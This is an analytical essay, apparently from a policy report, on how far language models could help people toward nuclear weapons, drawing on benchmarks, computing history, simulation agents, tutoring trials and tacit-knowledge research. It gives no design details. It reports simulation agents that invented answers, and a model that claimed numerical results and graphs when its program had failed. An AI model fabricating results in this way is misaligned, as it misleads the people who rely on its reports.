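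### Finding a planted error

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, tested whether models could find an error in papers known to contain one. They had either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro alter recent peer-reviewed machine learning papers so that a central claim in each no longer held, which produced 713 altered papers. They then asked five models to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the error among its first three choices in 19.2 percent of cases and among its first ten in 39.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest score for the first ten choices, at 19.8 percent.

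Models seem to have done better in an earlier test. According to *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey of the field, they found the errors that researchers had planted in 7 of 13 computer science papers. Thirteen papers are too few to give a reliable rate, and those errors may have been easier to find.

The models tested in FLAWS are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better. Low scores also don't rule out uplift, because a novice working alone might find almost none of these errors. Even human experts miss major errors in controlled studies, as Xi and colleagues note. A list of ten suspect passages that includes the real error 39 percent of the time could be a large improvement for someone able to check all ten. But a novice often can't check them, and may replace a correct passage with a wrong one.

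### The test that nobody can publish

None of these experiments involved nuclear weapons. In 2025 Wellerstein did publicly grade AI-generated diagrams of nuclear bombs, but his grades apply only to pictures and to that year's models. He is a historian who works from public records, so he could compare the diagrams with the open literature but not with secret drawings.

A model's pictures are also a poor guide to what it can explain in words. According to Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026), AI systems can write impressive text but still label pictures badly. SearchResearch's *AI image gen tools are great* (2026) gives everyday examples, including a supposed circuit diagram that shows only two open switches side by side. A model that draws an absurd bomb might still answer written questions well, and a convincing drawing could contain serious mistakes.

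A better test would have novices judge disputed claims from the open literature, with or without a model. The researchers would record how often each group accepted a false claim or rejected a true one, and how confident its members were. For many of the claims, only people with access to secret data could mark the answers, and the no-comment rule prevents them from publishing the correct ones.

Publishing only the total score might not be safe either. If the questions were public and a model got every one right, anyone could get the answer key by asking that model the same questions. On true-or-false questions, a score of zero would reveal just as much. Keeping the questions secret would avoid this, but outsiders could not tell whether the questions were difficult or relevant. Governments can run such a test in secret, but the public would have to trust the result.

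There is no public proof that language models can separate sound weapon claims from wrong ones, or that they can't. The available experiments support a weaker conclusion, that models often miss errors and can give too much weight to a claim because it is repeated.

Researchers could build a closer test from disputes that the government has since settled by declassifying the answer. Cleared experts may discuss information that they know is unclassified, so the test could have a public answer key. However, the answers may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score would reflect memory rather than judgement. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing a model on answers released after its training ended, with its search tool switched off.

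## Cheap computing, public physics codes and the limits of calculation

Someone who can't tell which of two published numbers is right may be able to calculate the answer. In the 1940s such calculations took a building full of people and machines, and for decades afterwards Western governments tried to keep fast computers away from their rivals. Almost anyone can now buy more computing power than those rivals could get, but faster computers do much less to help people check whether a result is correct.

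### Calculation by hand and by punched card

"Computer" was originally the name of a job. According to Lewis's *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), the hand-computing group at Los Alamos started in spring 1943 with about a dozen volunteers, many married to members of the scientific staff, and grew to 25 people. Mary Frankel, its first supervisor, broke each problem into steps simple enough to share out, and the computers did them on electromechanical desk calculators. They ran the more important calculations twice to catch mistakes.

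By late 1943 the hand-computing group couldn't keep up, so the laboratory ordered punched-card accounting machines from IBM. The IBM 601 read two numbers from a card, multiplied them and punched the result onto the same card, according to Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 601 Multiplying Punch*. When the machines arrived in April 1944, the physicist Richard Feynman arranged a race between the group and the machines. Archer's *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (2021) says the people kept pace for a couple of days and then tired.

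By a rough estimate, the three 601s the laboratory had ordered would have matched about 15 people with desk calculators, which explains why the race was so close. On one common exercise, a 601 was about five times as fast as a desk calculator, according to a recollection published by Columbia University Computing History.

Much of the later improvement came from better organisation. Lewis writes that the first full problem took three months and later ones about three weeks. Archer writes that the first calculation was finished in May 1944, so three months may be too long. The operators had been running one problem at a time, which left some machines idle. Colour-coding the cards let them run two or three problems at once. They also depended on Naomi Livesay, the only person at the laboratory with formal training on the machines. She worked out how to wire them for each operation and taught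 the others to run them.

A language model can now do much of Livesay's work, which was to turn equations into instructions for a machine. It would help less with another wartime problem, the theorists' limited knowledge of the materials they were modelling. They needed measurements from the laboratory's experimenters to improve their calculations.

### Export controls on fast computers

The United States and its allies set up a committee in 1949 to keep useful technology from the Soviet bloc, and computers were among the goods they restricted. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to export nearly any computer to a communist country. Mass production then made small machines impossible to track, and in January 1985 the US government lifted export controls on the first personal computers. It kept stricter rules for supercomputers and had coordinated those rules with Japan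 since 1984.

Officials classed a computer as a supercomputer if its estimated maximum speed reached a threshold, which they eventually expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. The threshold was 195 Mtops in 1991 and 1,500 in 1994. By then, new products from some makers of ordinary workstations counted as supercomputers.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that export controls on fast computers made sense only if three premises held: some important military problems required such computers, hostile countries were capable of working on those problems, and governments could control the machines. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the review, and Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control published it.

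The researchers concluded that governments could no longer control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, and expected this limit to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They found two groups of military uses above the limit, one starting at about 7,000 Mtops and the other at about 10,000. A threshold near either figure could still be justified, but only for a few years. The uses that justified it were mostly conventional, such as detailed weather forecasting for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles.

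Nuclear weapons had been one of the main reasons for the controls, because people believed that designing them took enormous computing power. Goodman and colleagues wrote that this "is not and never was true". They judged that people with the right expertise could repeat the first designs without any computer, and that a personal computer would make the calculations much easier. They thought controls could still slow countries that already had nuclear weapons and wanted better ones, but that even for those countries, data from nuclear tests was more important than fast computers.

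GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by congressional auditors, found no empirical evidence for the Stanford study's claim that governments could not control fast computers. The auditors' own enquiries suggested that countries such as Russia and China could not easily buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from non-American suppliers. They also complained that the study described only American uses of fast computers, although its sponsors had asked what other countries could do with them. The government had already relaxed the rules in 1996, and the number of export licences it issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Seventeen of the computers exported without a licence went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

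These criticisms weaken the study's third premise, about control, more than its judgement about nuclear weapons. The auditors themselves described a 1998 Department of Energy study that supported that judgement. It found that the value of a fast computer depended on the weapon's complexity and, even more, on having relevant test data. Personal computers were adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state was likely to produce, but India and Pakistan could perhaps make better use of fast computers after their May 1998 tests had given them data.

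The agreement is informative because the two studies had different sponsors and purposes. But both rely on the opinions of people with access to secret work, and outsiders cannot check those opinions.

### How far computing has come

The table compares the speeds of these machines in operations per second. The figure for a person with a desk calculator is based on an assumed rate of one multiplication every ten seconds. The laptop figure is the theoretical maximum for a processor with eight cores, each running 4 billion cycles a second and completing 16 operations per cycle.

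| Means of calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One person with a desk calculator | 0.1 |
| One IBM 601 | 0.5 |
| The hand-computing group of 25 | 2.5 |
| IBM electronic multiplier, 1947 | 59 |
| US–Japanese supercomputer threshold, from 1984 | 100 million |
| The same threshold, 1994 | 1.5 billion |
| Limit of effective control, 1995 | 4 to 5 billion |
| Ordinary laptop today | 512 billion |
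| El Capitan, a US supercomputer | 1.7 billion billion |

The figure for the 1947 machine is based on its multiplication time of 17 milliseconds, which Columbia University Computing History quotes from a talk given that year. El Capitan's speed comes from class slides by Harikrishnan. The entries are only roughly comparable, because a theoretical maximum is higher than the speed a real program reaches.

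Even a program that used one percent of the laptop's capacity would do in one second what would have taken the hand-computing group about 65 years of nonstop work. The laptop's theoretical speed is more than 100 times the limit of effective control in the Stanford study.

If the first designers managed with a few operations a second, a lack of computing power can't be what stops anyone today. More computing power therefore adds little to *k*, the chance of reaching an adequate design. It can still save time by letting a designer try many variations in an afternoon, but home computers made that possible long before language models existed.

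The American weapons laboratories still buy some of the fastest computers in the world, including El Capitan, which was built for them. But their task is different, because they have to vouch for complex military warheads as they age. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) explains that detailed simulation then became necessary for judging significant changes to existing weapons. The laboratories can compare their simulations with records from more than a thousand earlier tests. Even so, a report quoted by the trade publication Exchange Monitor (2023) says that understanding of some phenomena central to modern weapons "remains incomplete".

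### A precise answer that is wrong

Running a program shows only that it produces an answer. *Verification* means checking that the answer correctly solves the program's equations. *Validation* means comparing the answer with real measurements to learn whether the equations and their inputs describe the world well enough.

Suppose a program calculates how fast a large raindrop hits the ground after falling one kilometre. The program leaves out air resistance, so gravity adds 9.81 metres per second to the drop's speed every second. It calculates the fall in short time steps, and shorter steps should make the answer more accurate. With steps of one second, the final speed is 147.15 metres per second. Steps of a tenth of a second give 141.26, steps of a hundredth give 140.18, and steps of a thousandth give 140.08. The exact solution of the equations is 140.07, so the program passes verification.

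A real raindrop of that size lands at about 9 metres per second, so the calculated speed is more than 15 times too high. A faster computer would give that speed to more decimal places without correcting the error.

Measurements can fail to reveal such a mistake. A tenth of a second into the fall, the program gives a speed of 0.981 metres per second, while the true speed would be about 0.977 if air resistance grows with the square of the speed. Someone who could measure only the start of the fall would find the program accurate to within half a percent and might trust it for the whole kilometre. Similarly, a simulation that matches experiments under ordinary conditions can be wrong under extreme ones.

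A program can use the correct equations and still give the wrong answer. Once it includes air resistance, it needs a number for how strongly the air slows a drop of that shape. If this number is a quarter of the true value, the calculated landing speed is about 18 metres per second instead of 9. The right value comes from measurements, which anyone can look up for raindrops.

Each of these mistakes needs a different fix. A programmer can correct the steps, and a physicist would notice the missing air resistance, but neither can reliably work out how strong it is without data. The Livermore physicists had staff to run their calculations, but they still had to decide what to calculate and what the results meant.

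### Who may use which programs

A *physics code* is a computer program that simulates a physical process, such as the flow of heat or the movement of particles through matter. Access to these programs falls broadly into three tiers.

Anyone can download the public codes without identifying themselves, and the download often includes the source code, manuals and example problems. Universities and civil laboratories publish the codes so that other researchers can check and extend their work.

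Users must apply for or buy a licensed code. The distributor may ask about the user's employer, nationality and purpose, forbid copying, and refuse some applicants. Export control laws may treat sending the code abroad, or helping a foreigner use it, as an export that needs permission. These checks deter casual misuse and leave a record, but they can't prevent an approved user from passing on a copy.

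Weapons laboratories restrict their secret codes to people with a security clearance and a need to use them. Much of what the laboratories protect is data. Goodman and colleagues note that American weapon models were partly based on test results, and that designers refined them as testing continued. A copy of the equations without those results would be much less useful.

A language model can make public codes easier to use, which helps people who couldn't otherwise operate them. It might also write a substitute for part of a licensed program. Stewart expected models to act at first as interfaces to existing software, and thought they might eventually make specialist software unnecessary. But a substitute would lack the original's history of comparison with experiments, so its user would have to start validation again. A model also can't reproduce secret test data that it has never seen.

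### What models can do with simulation software

In 2024, one could reasonably point out that developers had not trained language models to build simulations. Since then, researchers have connected these models to simulation programs as agents that write the input, run the program, read the error messages and try again.

Several of these projects concern civil nuclear engineering. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an agent that uses documents and images to prepare input files for SAM, a program that simulates civil reactors. *PHITSBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems prepare input files for a program that simulates radiation. It scores the systems by running their files, because a file can look right and still fail.

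An input file can also run and still be wrong. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) identifies recurring failures when language models write or revise input for simulations, work that now includes simulating heat and fluid flow in reactors. Some input contains parts that the program cannot accept, which produces an error message. In other cases, the model assigns a permitted value or material to the wrong region, or follows a different schedule from the one the user requested, and the program may run normally but simulate the wrong thing. When a model tries to repair an error, it may also damage parts that were working, or remove the feature that caused the error even though the user had asked for that feature.

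Tests in other fields give an idea of how often agents fail. In *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026), an agent had to simulate a particle detector from a written request. Its results matched a reference simulation of the same set-up in 21 of 50 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be from 29 to 56 percent. Only four runs ended with an error message that the agent couldn't resolve. In four others the simulation finished, but the agent recorded no comparison, usually because it couldn't find the reference file.

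That success rate may overstate how well the agent would do on a new problem, since the researchers had used the same request while developing the agent's tools. They also told the agent how closely its output matched the reference so that it could try again, but a user with a new problem would have no reference.

*Molecular dynamics*, the simulation of how atoms and molecules move, proved harder. *MDGYM* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, fully solved only 21 percent of the easy tasks and did much worse on the difficult ones. Plain programming mistakes made up 37 percent of the errors in Claude Code's failed attempts and 50 percent in Codex's. It is more worrying for anyone who would rely on such an agent that, in some tests, agents gave answers more often than they ran simulations, which strongly suggests that they invented some of the answers.

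*MDGYM* takes the consistent failures as a sign that the difficulty lies in the field rather than in any particular model. That may be so, but the fact that several models from the same period failed doesn't show that later ones will too.

Another test had much better results. *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gave several models three quantum physics problems, with five runs each. The best system used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, and divided the work among specialised agents that planned, programmed, ran and checked the simulation. It received a perfect score in 87 percent of its runs, or about 13 out of 15, and one of its workflows took 20 steps without human intervention. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not divide the work this way, sometimes reported numerical results and finished graphs when its program had failed and produced nothing.

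These success rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and scoring differed. They do show that models can now carry out some complete scientific simulations by themselves, and that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. The best current models are also more capable than several of those tested. But the evidence so far doesn't support trusting a model's results without checking them.

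None of these success rates measures uplift, because the tests did not include beginners working without a model. An agent that succeeds in 42 percent of runs could greatly help a beginner who would otherwise need months to learn a simulation program, but an experienced user might write the input faster than they could check the agent's work for mistakes.

### Judging a simulation without test data

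An unreliable agent is much more useful to someone who can recognise a correct result. If each run succeeds 42 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 93 percent. A user with a reference result to check against can then pick out a correct answer, while other users may not know which of the five to believe.

Agreement among the runs, like agreement among texts copied from one another, is weak evidence if they share a mistake. For example, five agents that all leave out air resistance will all calculate that the raindrop lands at 140 metres per second.

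A language model can do a good deal of verification. It can shorten the steps, compare the program's results with known exact solutions, and look for mistakes in the code. It can also point out a missing physical effect if textbooks describe it, which helps a beginner who would not have thought of it.

Validation is harder to replace because it depends on measurements. When those measurements are secret, a model can still vary the uncertain inputs and report how much the answer changes. If the results range from 5 to 20, the user learns that the simulation is uncertain, but not which value is correct. The model may also leave out an unpublished effect, in which case the true value could lie outside the range.

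Allison and Herzog think governments can increasingly replace full-scale tests with simulations, which other countries are less likely to notice. Their argument is most convincing for a government that already has test data to check its simulations against. The two studies from the 1990s suggest that, for a new programme, it holds only for simple designs.

Experts contribute judgement as well as data. An experienced engineer may know which results look suspicious, which approximations usually fail and when a calculation isn't worth running. Goodman and colleagues called the long experience of American practitioners a strategic asset that other countries would find hard to copy. A model may have learned some of this judgement from published work in civil fields. Researchers could test it in those fields with blind exercises like those reactor engineers already run, in which teams submit predictions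 before they see the measurements. The model would also have to estimate the error in each simulation it produced.

A good score would show sound judgement about reactors, but not necessarily about weapons, where conditions are more extreme and practitioners' experience is largely secret. How much this gap matters depends on the user's aim. A military that needs a warhead with a dependable yield has to know how far to trust its simulations, but a group that would accept a crude device depends less on accurate predictions, so the lack of test data is less of an obstacle to it.

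## Tailored guidance and knowledge that is not written down

The committee that answered the Livermore physicists' questions gave them correct answers but didn't tell them when their approach was wrong. In that respect it was more like a textbook than a tutor, who can respond when a student has misunderstood something.

Suppose a child adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. A textbook can only repeat the correct method. A tutor asks how the child got the answer, learns that they added the top and bottom numbers separately, and asks whether two fifths is more or less than a half. Once the child sees that their total is smaller than the half they started with, the tutor sets an easier sum, a half plus a quarter, and chooses the next one based on the result.

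A language model can hold this kind of conversation, but its only information about the learner's work is what the learner tells or shows it. A child can write out every step of a sum, but someone whose bread won't rise may never mention that the kitchen is cold, because they don't know that it matters.

### How well models teach

In ordinary subjects, models seem to tutor about as well as people do. *StudentBench* (2026) compares how much 2,383 people improved on questions from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, after tutoring from a model, tutoring from a human expert or no tutoring. The models' results were statistically equivalent to the experts', meaning any difference was probably smaller than a margin the researchers had chosen. One model matched the experts for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor. The best model also beat the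 human tutors in five of the seven subject areas, though picking the best of several models favours the models in this comparison.

An expert tutor is a high standard to compare a model against. People working in secret can rarely hire one, because the expert might refuse or call the police. A model that is no better than a human tutor could therefore add a lot for someone who would otherwise have only a library.

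*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the company Eedi, 2025) reports a similar result from a smaller trial, which tested a model trained for teaching with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by the model solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for those who had only human tutors. Google and Eedi ran the trial and also supplied the model and the teaching platform, and they described the trial as exploratory.

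A model could teach very well in general and still teach mistakes about weapon design, because the correct answers are secret and the sources are disputed. Mathematics and the GRE, by contrast, have agreed answers and plenty of published practice questions.

### Better work and less learning

People can also do better work with a model while learning less. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) discusses a trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish high schools. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved more practice problems but did worse on an exam they took without it. The paper also cites a study by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test they took without help.

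Their own experiment was more encouraging. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Roughly half could use AI, and the rest only ordinary sources. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the students with access to AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later the gap was 3.9 points. Only about 70 percent of the students with access to AI used it, so if access made no difference to the rest, the users' initial gain averaged about 10 points.

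A week later, when the students wrote without AI, those who had asked it to explain the material kept some of their advantage. Those who had it write for them had handed in better essays on the day but kept none of that advantage. This comparison is weak, because the students chose how to use AI and only 9 percent of the users, about seven people, mainly had it write for them.

Teachers may be able to steer students towards the more useful approach. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 7,200 students, AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses improved results on supervised exams. A novice with a secret project has no instructor to design the tool, but a well-informed user could ask a model for hints instead of answers.

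It may not matter whether such a novice learns anything, since uplift depends on what people can do with the model. If the model is available throughout the project, its users can let it do the calculations without understanding them. But then they are unlikely to notice its mistakes, and if they run into a problem at the workbench that they don't know how to describe to the model, they will lack the knowledge to solve it themselves.

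How much people benefit from a model may also depend on their experience. According to Contractor and Reyes, Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. If this pattern holds in technical fields, a group that already has specialists would learn more from a model than a group of beginners would.

These studies lasted between an hour and a few semesters, so they don't show how much of a physicist's years of training a tutor could replace.

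### The argument that the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to put into writing. Some of this knowledge may be impossible to teach through explanation alone. In a newspaper summary of their argument, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain.

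If designers stopped work and retired without training successors, much of their tacit knowledge would be lost. The textbooks would survive, but a later programme would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear weapons could be uninvented in this qualified sense.

Their evidence begins with the Manhattan Project's expectations, which MacKenzie describes in a later version of the argument in his book *Knowing Machines*. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were there because the laboratory had taken on extra work with plutonium, but many were solving practical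 engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who said that even their best computer programs left out some of the physics, so they needed judgement to decide which results to trust. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One man tried to write a secret textbook of everything designers knew, but gave up. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

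The designers had an interest in saying this, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and their case was stronger the more their work depended on experience with tests. MacKenzie acknowledges this but points out that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists. He thinks a more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, which leave much less room for error than simple ones. Their testimony, though strong evidence about military warheads, is therefore weak evidence about a crude device.

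### How later programmes rebuilt the knowledge

The remaining evidence is the history of other countries' programmes. If written knowledge were enough, a country with a good description of a working bomb should have been able to copy it quickly. The table uses MacKenzie's dates.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help from earlier designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
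| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | A spy's detailed description, but no designers |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Very little on design, more on other work |

The Soviet programme set out to copy the American bomb, but its scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. An official questioned why their leader, Yuli Khariton, needed as many as 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. The British had more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory. But none of them had seen every part of the work, and knowing what a finished component should be like wasn't enough to make it. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to master it.

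The need to produce fissile material may also explain these delays, since each country in the table had to make its own. As MacKenzie says, nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had been ready from the start. The Livermore laboratory didn't have this problem, because it could draw on American stocks. It also had full access to Los Alamos's documents, yet it opened in 1952 and had no successful test until 1955. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, so its failures don't show that copying is difficult.

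The same history supports the opposite conclusion. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with earlier designers, and the first test by each new nuclear state seems to have worked. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* adds that a feared exodus of weapon scientists from the former Soviet Union didn't happen, although new programmes went ahead elsewhere. The governments running those programmes must have found or trained people another way.

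The Nth Country Experiment supports the same conclusion, because its three physicists produced their design without an apprenticeship. But they could assume a perfect workshop, so they never needed the practical skills that occupied many of the staff at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that others can rebuild the knowledge. Later programmes had the advantage of knowing the task was possible, they note, and people can learn relevant skills in civilian industries such as nuclear power. They also write that nothing in their research ruled out a group building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. Their claim is therefore about the time and effort needed. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, because the need for it slows a programme and gives intelligence agencies longer to discover it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the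 erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

### Two views of what a model can pass on

Allison and Herzog think that AI could remove much of this friction. In their worst case, the most advanced systems might rival entire weapon design teams within a few years, especially in "compressing tacit knowledge". They raise the possibility that models will replace skilled staff, citing several earlier works, including a 2025 chapter by Kaplow and Musto, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*.

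Allison and Herzog also answer a more optimistic argument by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggested in 2025 that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. In the past, complicated equipment, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions have slowed such programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations.

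The analogy supports only part of their claim. Drone racers could already fly drones, which was the skill the army needed, but people who are good at using chatbots don't necessarily know how to machine metal or run a laboratory.

On the opposing view, a model trained on text can't supply a skill that nobody recorded. For example, it can't learn from the textbook that the designer failed to write. Iraq's nuclear programme is probably the closest historical test. Its staff had searched the open literature thoroughly, had ample computing power and bought much of the equipment they needed from Western companies. MacKenzie reports that the programme still lacked skilled people and had no finished practical design by 1991. Iraq therefore had much of what a model can offer, apart from tutoring, and it wasn't enough. The case isn't decisive, because Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 had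 pushed the programme towards a more difficult way of producing material.

However, this view assumes that a tutor must have a skill to help someone acquire it. A running coach can notice what athletes are doing wrong even if the coach is slower than they are. A model that has read thousands of accounts of failed experiments in ordinary chemistry or engineering might suggest what to check next, even if nobody had described the exact problem.

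### Facts, judgement and manual skill

People use the word "tacit" for several kinds of knowledge, and a model is more likely to convey some than others. An *undocumented fact* is something a person knows but never wrote down, such as that a particular oven runs hot. *Practical judgement* is the ability to tell which differences matter. *Manual skill* is control of the hands, guided by sight and touch.

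| What the learner lacks | Conversation | Image | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented fact | Can convey all of it, if the model has it | Can reveal some facts | Can help the learner rediscover it |
| Practical judgement | Can convey a verdict and reasons | Can show the case to be judged | Can show that something has changed, but not always whether it matters |
| Manual skill | Can convey advice about technique | Can show posture and results | Can give quick feedback during practice |

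An undocumented fact may take only a sentence to pass on, but if it is missing from a model's training data, the web and what the user says, the model can only guess or propose a test. In the oven example, the user could settle the matter with a thermometer. MacKenzie concedes that some of what the Los Alamos physicists lacked may have been knowledge already written down in metallurgy and other branches of engineering. If so, a model could supply more of the missing knowledge than the argument from tacit knowledge suggests. No public study has measured how often models fill gaps that the written record leaves open.

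There is some evidence that people can exercise practical judgement from a distance. Factories that made American nuclear weapons sent the laboratories reports on parts with small nicks and scratches, and designers decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. The designers could put their decisions in a document, even though they could not write down the experience behind them. A model could also give its decisions in writing, so its usefulness depends on whether those decisions are sound.

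In civilian work the evidence on this is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggesting that customer-support workers learned from working with AI. Those workers do their job in words, so nearly all of it is available to a model. The simulation agents that invented results or gave up after an error show that judgement can fail even when all the work happens on a computer.

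Manual skill is the hardest kind of knowledge to convey. MacKenzie's sources said that computer-controlled machine tools had reduced the need for skilled machinists but not removed it. In one manufacturing step, workers checked a surface by eye because none of the instruments they had tried did as well. Cameras and software have improved a great deal since then, so this example shows only what the sensors of the time could not do. The tutoring trials measured learning with written questions and essays, so they didn't test manual skill. Trials in which novices worked in biology laboratories are more relevant.

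A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a model might help with practice. Suppose a learner needs 40 attempts to master a task, and each attempt takes 6 hours of work and 4 hours of figuring out what went wrong. The total is 400 hours. A model that cuts those 4 hours to 1 reduces the total to 280 hours, a saving of 30 percent. If its advice also halves the number of attempts, the total falls to 140 hours. Explaining failures can't save more than the time people spend trying to understand them, so larger savings require advice good enough to prevent failures.

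Practising faster doesn't create the organisation that a weapons programme needs. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal Studies in Intelligence, includes institutions that can manage a large construction project among the things a new nuclear state needs. A model can draft plans and schedules for such an institution, but people still have to trust one another, keep the secret and stay with the project for years. Each practice attempt also uses equipment and materials that somebody had to buy, and a group with a small amount of stolen material can't use much of it for practice.

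## Which actors would gain: individuals, armed groups and states

An individual, an armed group and a state could use the same answer from a language model very differently, because they face different barriers.

| Actor | Main barrier | What a model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | Nearly everything, above all material | Understanding of the physics |
| Armed group without material | Obtaining it | Planning of a theft or purchase |
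| Armed group with material | Design and fabrication | Quality of the design, and perhaps some of the building |
| State without material | Producing it without being caught | Speed, and the number of specialists needed |
| State with material and trained staff | The political decision, then time and secrecy | Speed |

### Individuals and armed groups

An individual could get the largest relative uplift of any actor and still pose almost no danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone working alone has one chance in 100,000 of obtaining material (*m*), a 1 percent chance of then reaching an adequate design (*k*) and a 1 percent chance of building it (*b*). The chance of success is one in a billion. A model that raises *k* to 50 percent makes success fifty times as likely, but the chance is still one in 20 million.

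The main exception is someone who works with fissile material, for whom m may not be tiny. Individuals can also join groups, where the other members' skills matter as much as their own.

Once a group has material, its chance of success is k × b, where k covers design and b covers fabrication. Suppose a group of physicists has a k of 0.6 and a b of 0.2, and a group of machinists has a k of 0.2 and a b of 0.6. Both have a 12 percent chance. Perfect help with design would raise the physicists' chance to 20 percent and the machinists' to 60 percent. The physicists would need help with fabrication, which is harder for a model to give because it depends more on tacit knowledge.

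### An accelerator or an equaliser

Some people expect AI to close the gap between weak and strong actors. The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) claims that AI can help people acquire weapons of mass destruction even if they lack the knowledge to produce fissile or toxic materials.

Most of the specialists consulted for *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) disagreed. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency that works against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, sponsored the year-long study. It began with a literature review and interviews, followed by a survey of about 150 questions on those weapons. Respondents rated their agreement with some statements and gave written answers to other questions. They saw only the parts relevant to their expertise and could skip questions, so most of the core nuclear questions drew between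 20 and 42 answers. Experts then discussed the results at a workshop and considered how the technology might develop over five to ten years.

The respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser". They thought it could speed up or improve many stages of a weapon programme, but would mostly help those who already had expertise and resources. Many of the experts interviewed added that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice.

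That view is reasonable for a person working alone but less convincing for a group, where one member can ask the questions and another can do the work. Specialists also ask basic questions when a project takes them outside their field.

On nuclear weapons, most respondents thought *predictive AI*, which finds patterns in specialised data, could help with design if good data were available. They expected less from *generative AI*, which includes language models. They thought it could help modestly with three-dimensional modelling but less with specialised or classified designs. They thought AI might help to improve and troubleshoot enrichment, though a lack of data and the complexity of the process would limit the benefit. They expected 3D printing and robots to make some parts easier to manufacture but doubted this would apply to the most sensitive ones.

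The word "accelerator" therefore describes AI as a whole better than it describes chatbots. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that this distinction is becoming less useful because newer systems combine both kinds of AI. A language model that writes software can also help someone with suitable data build a predictive model.

The study is hard to assess because it gives no percentages. "Most respondents" could mean 11 people out of 20, or nearly everyone. Bajema and Zarka sought people who advise or support government decision-makers, and most came from the United States and allied countries. They may know more than outsiders about real weapon programmes, but they may also share assumptions.

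The experts gave their opinions by September 2025, so they had not seen the models released in 2026. Their points about material and hands-on skill are probably less outdated than their points about models inventing facts or struggling with specialised work. Bajema and Zarka warn that their assessment could change quickly. They expect AI to matter much more if it gains control of capable robots, masters the basic laws of physics or begins to advance science by itself. By the summer of 2026, Shaw, Herzog and Potter were arguing in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that a company's decision to release an advanced model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

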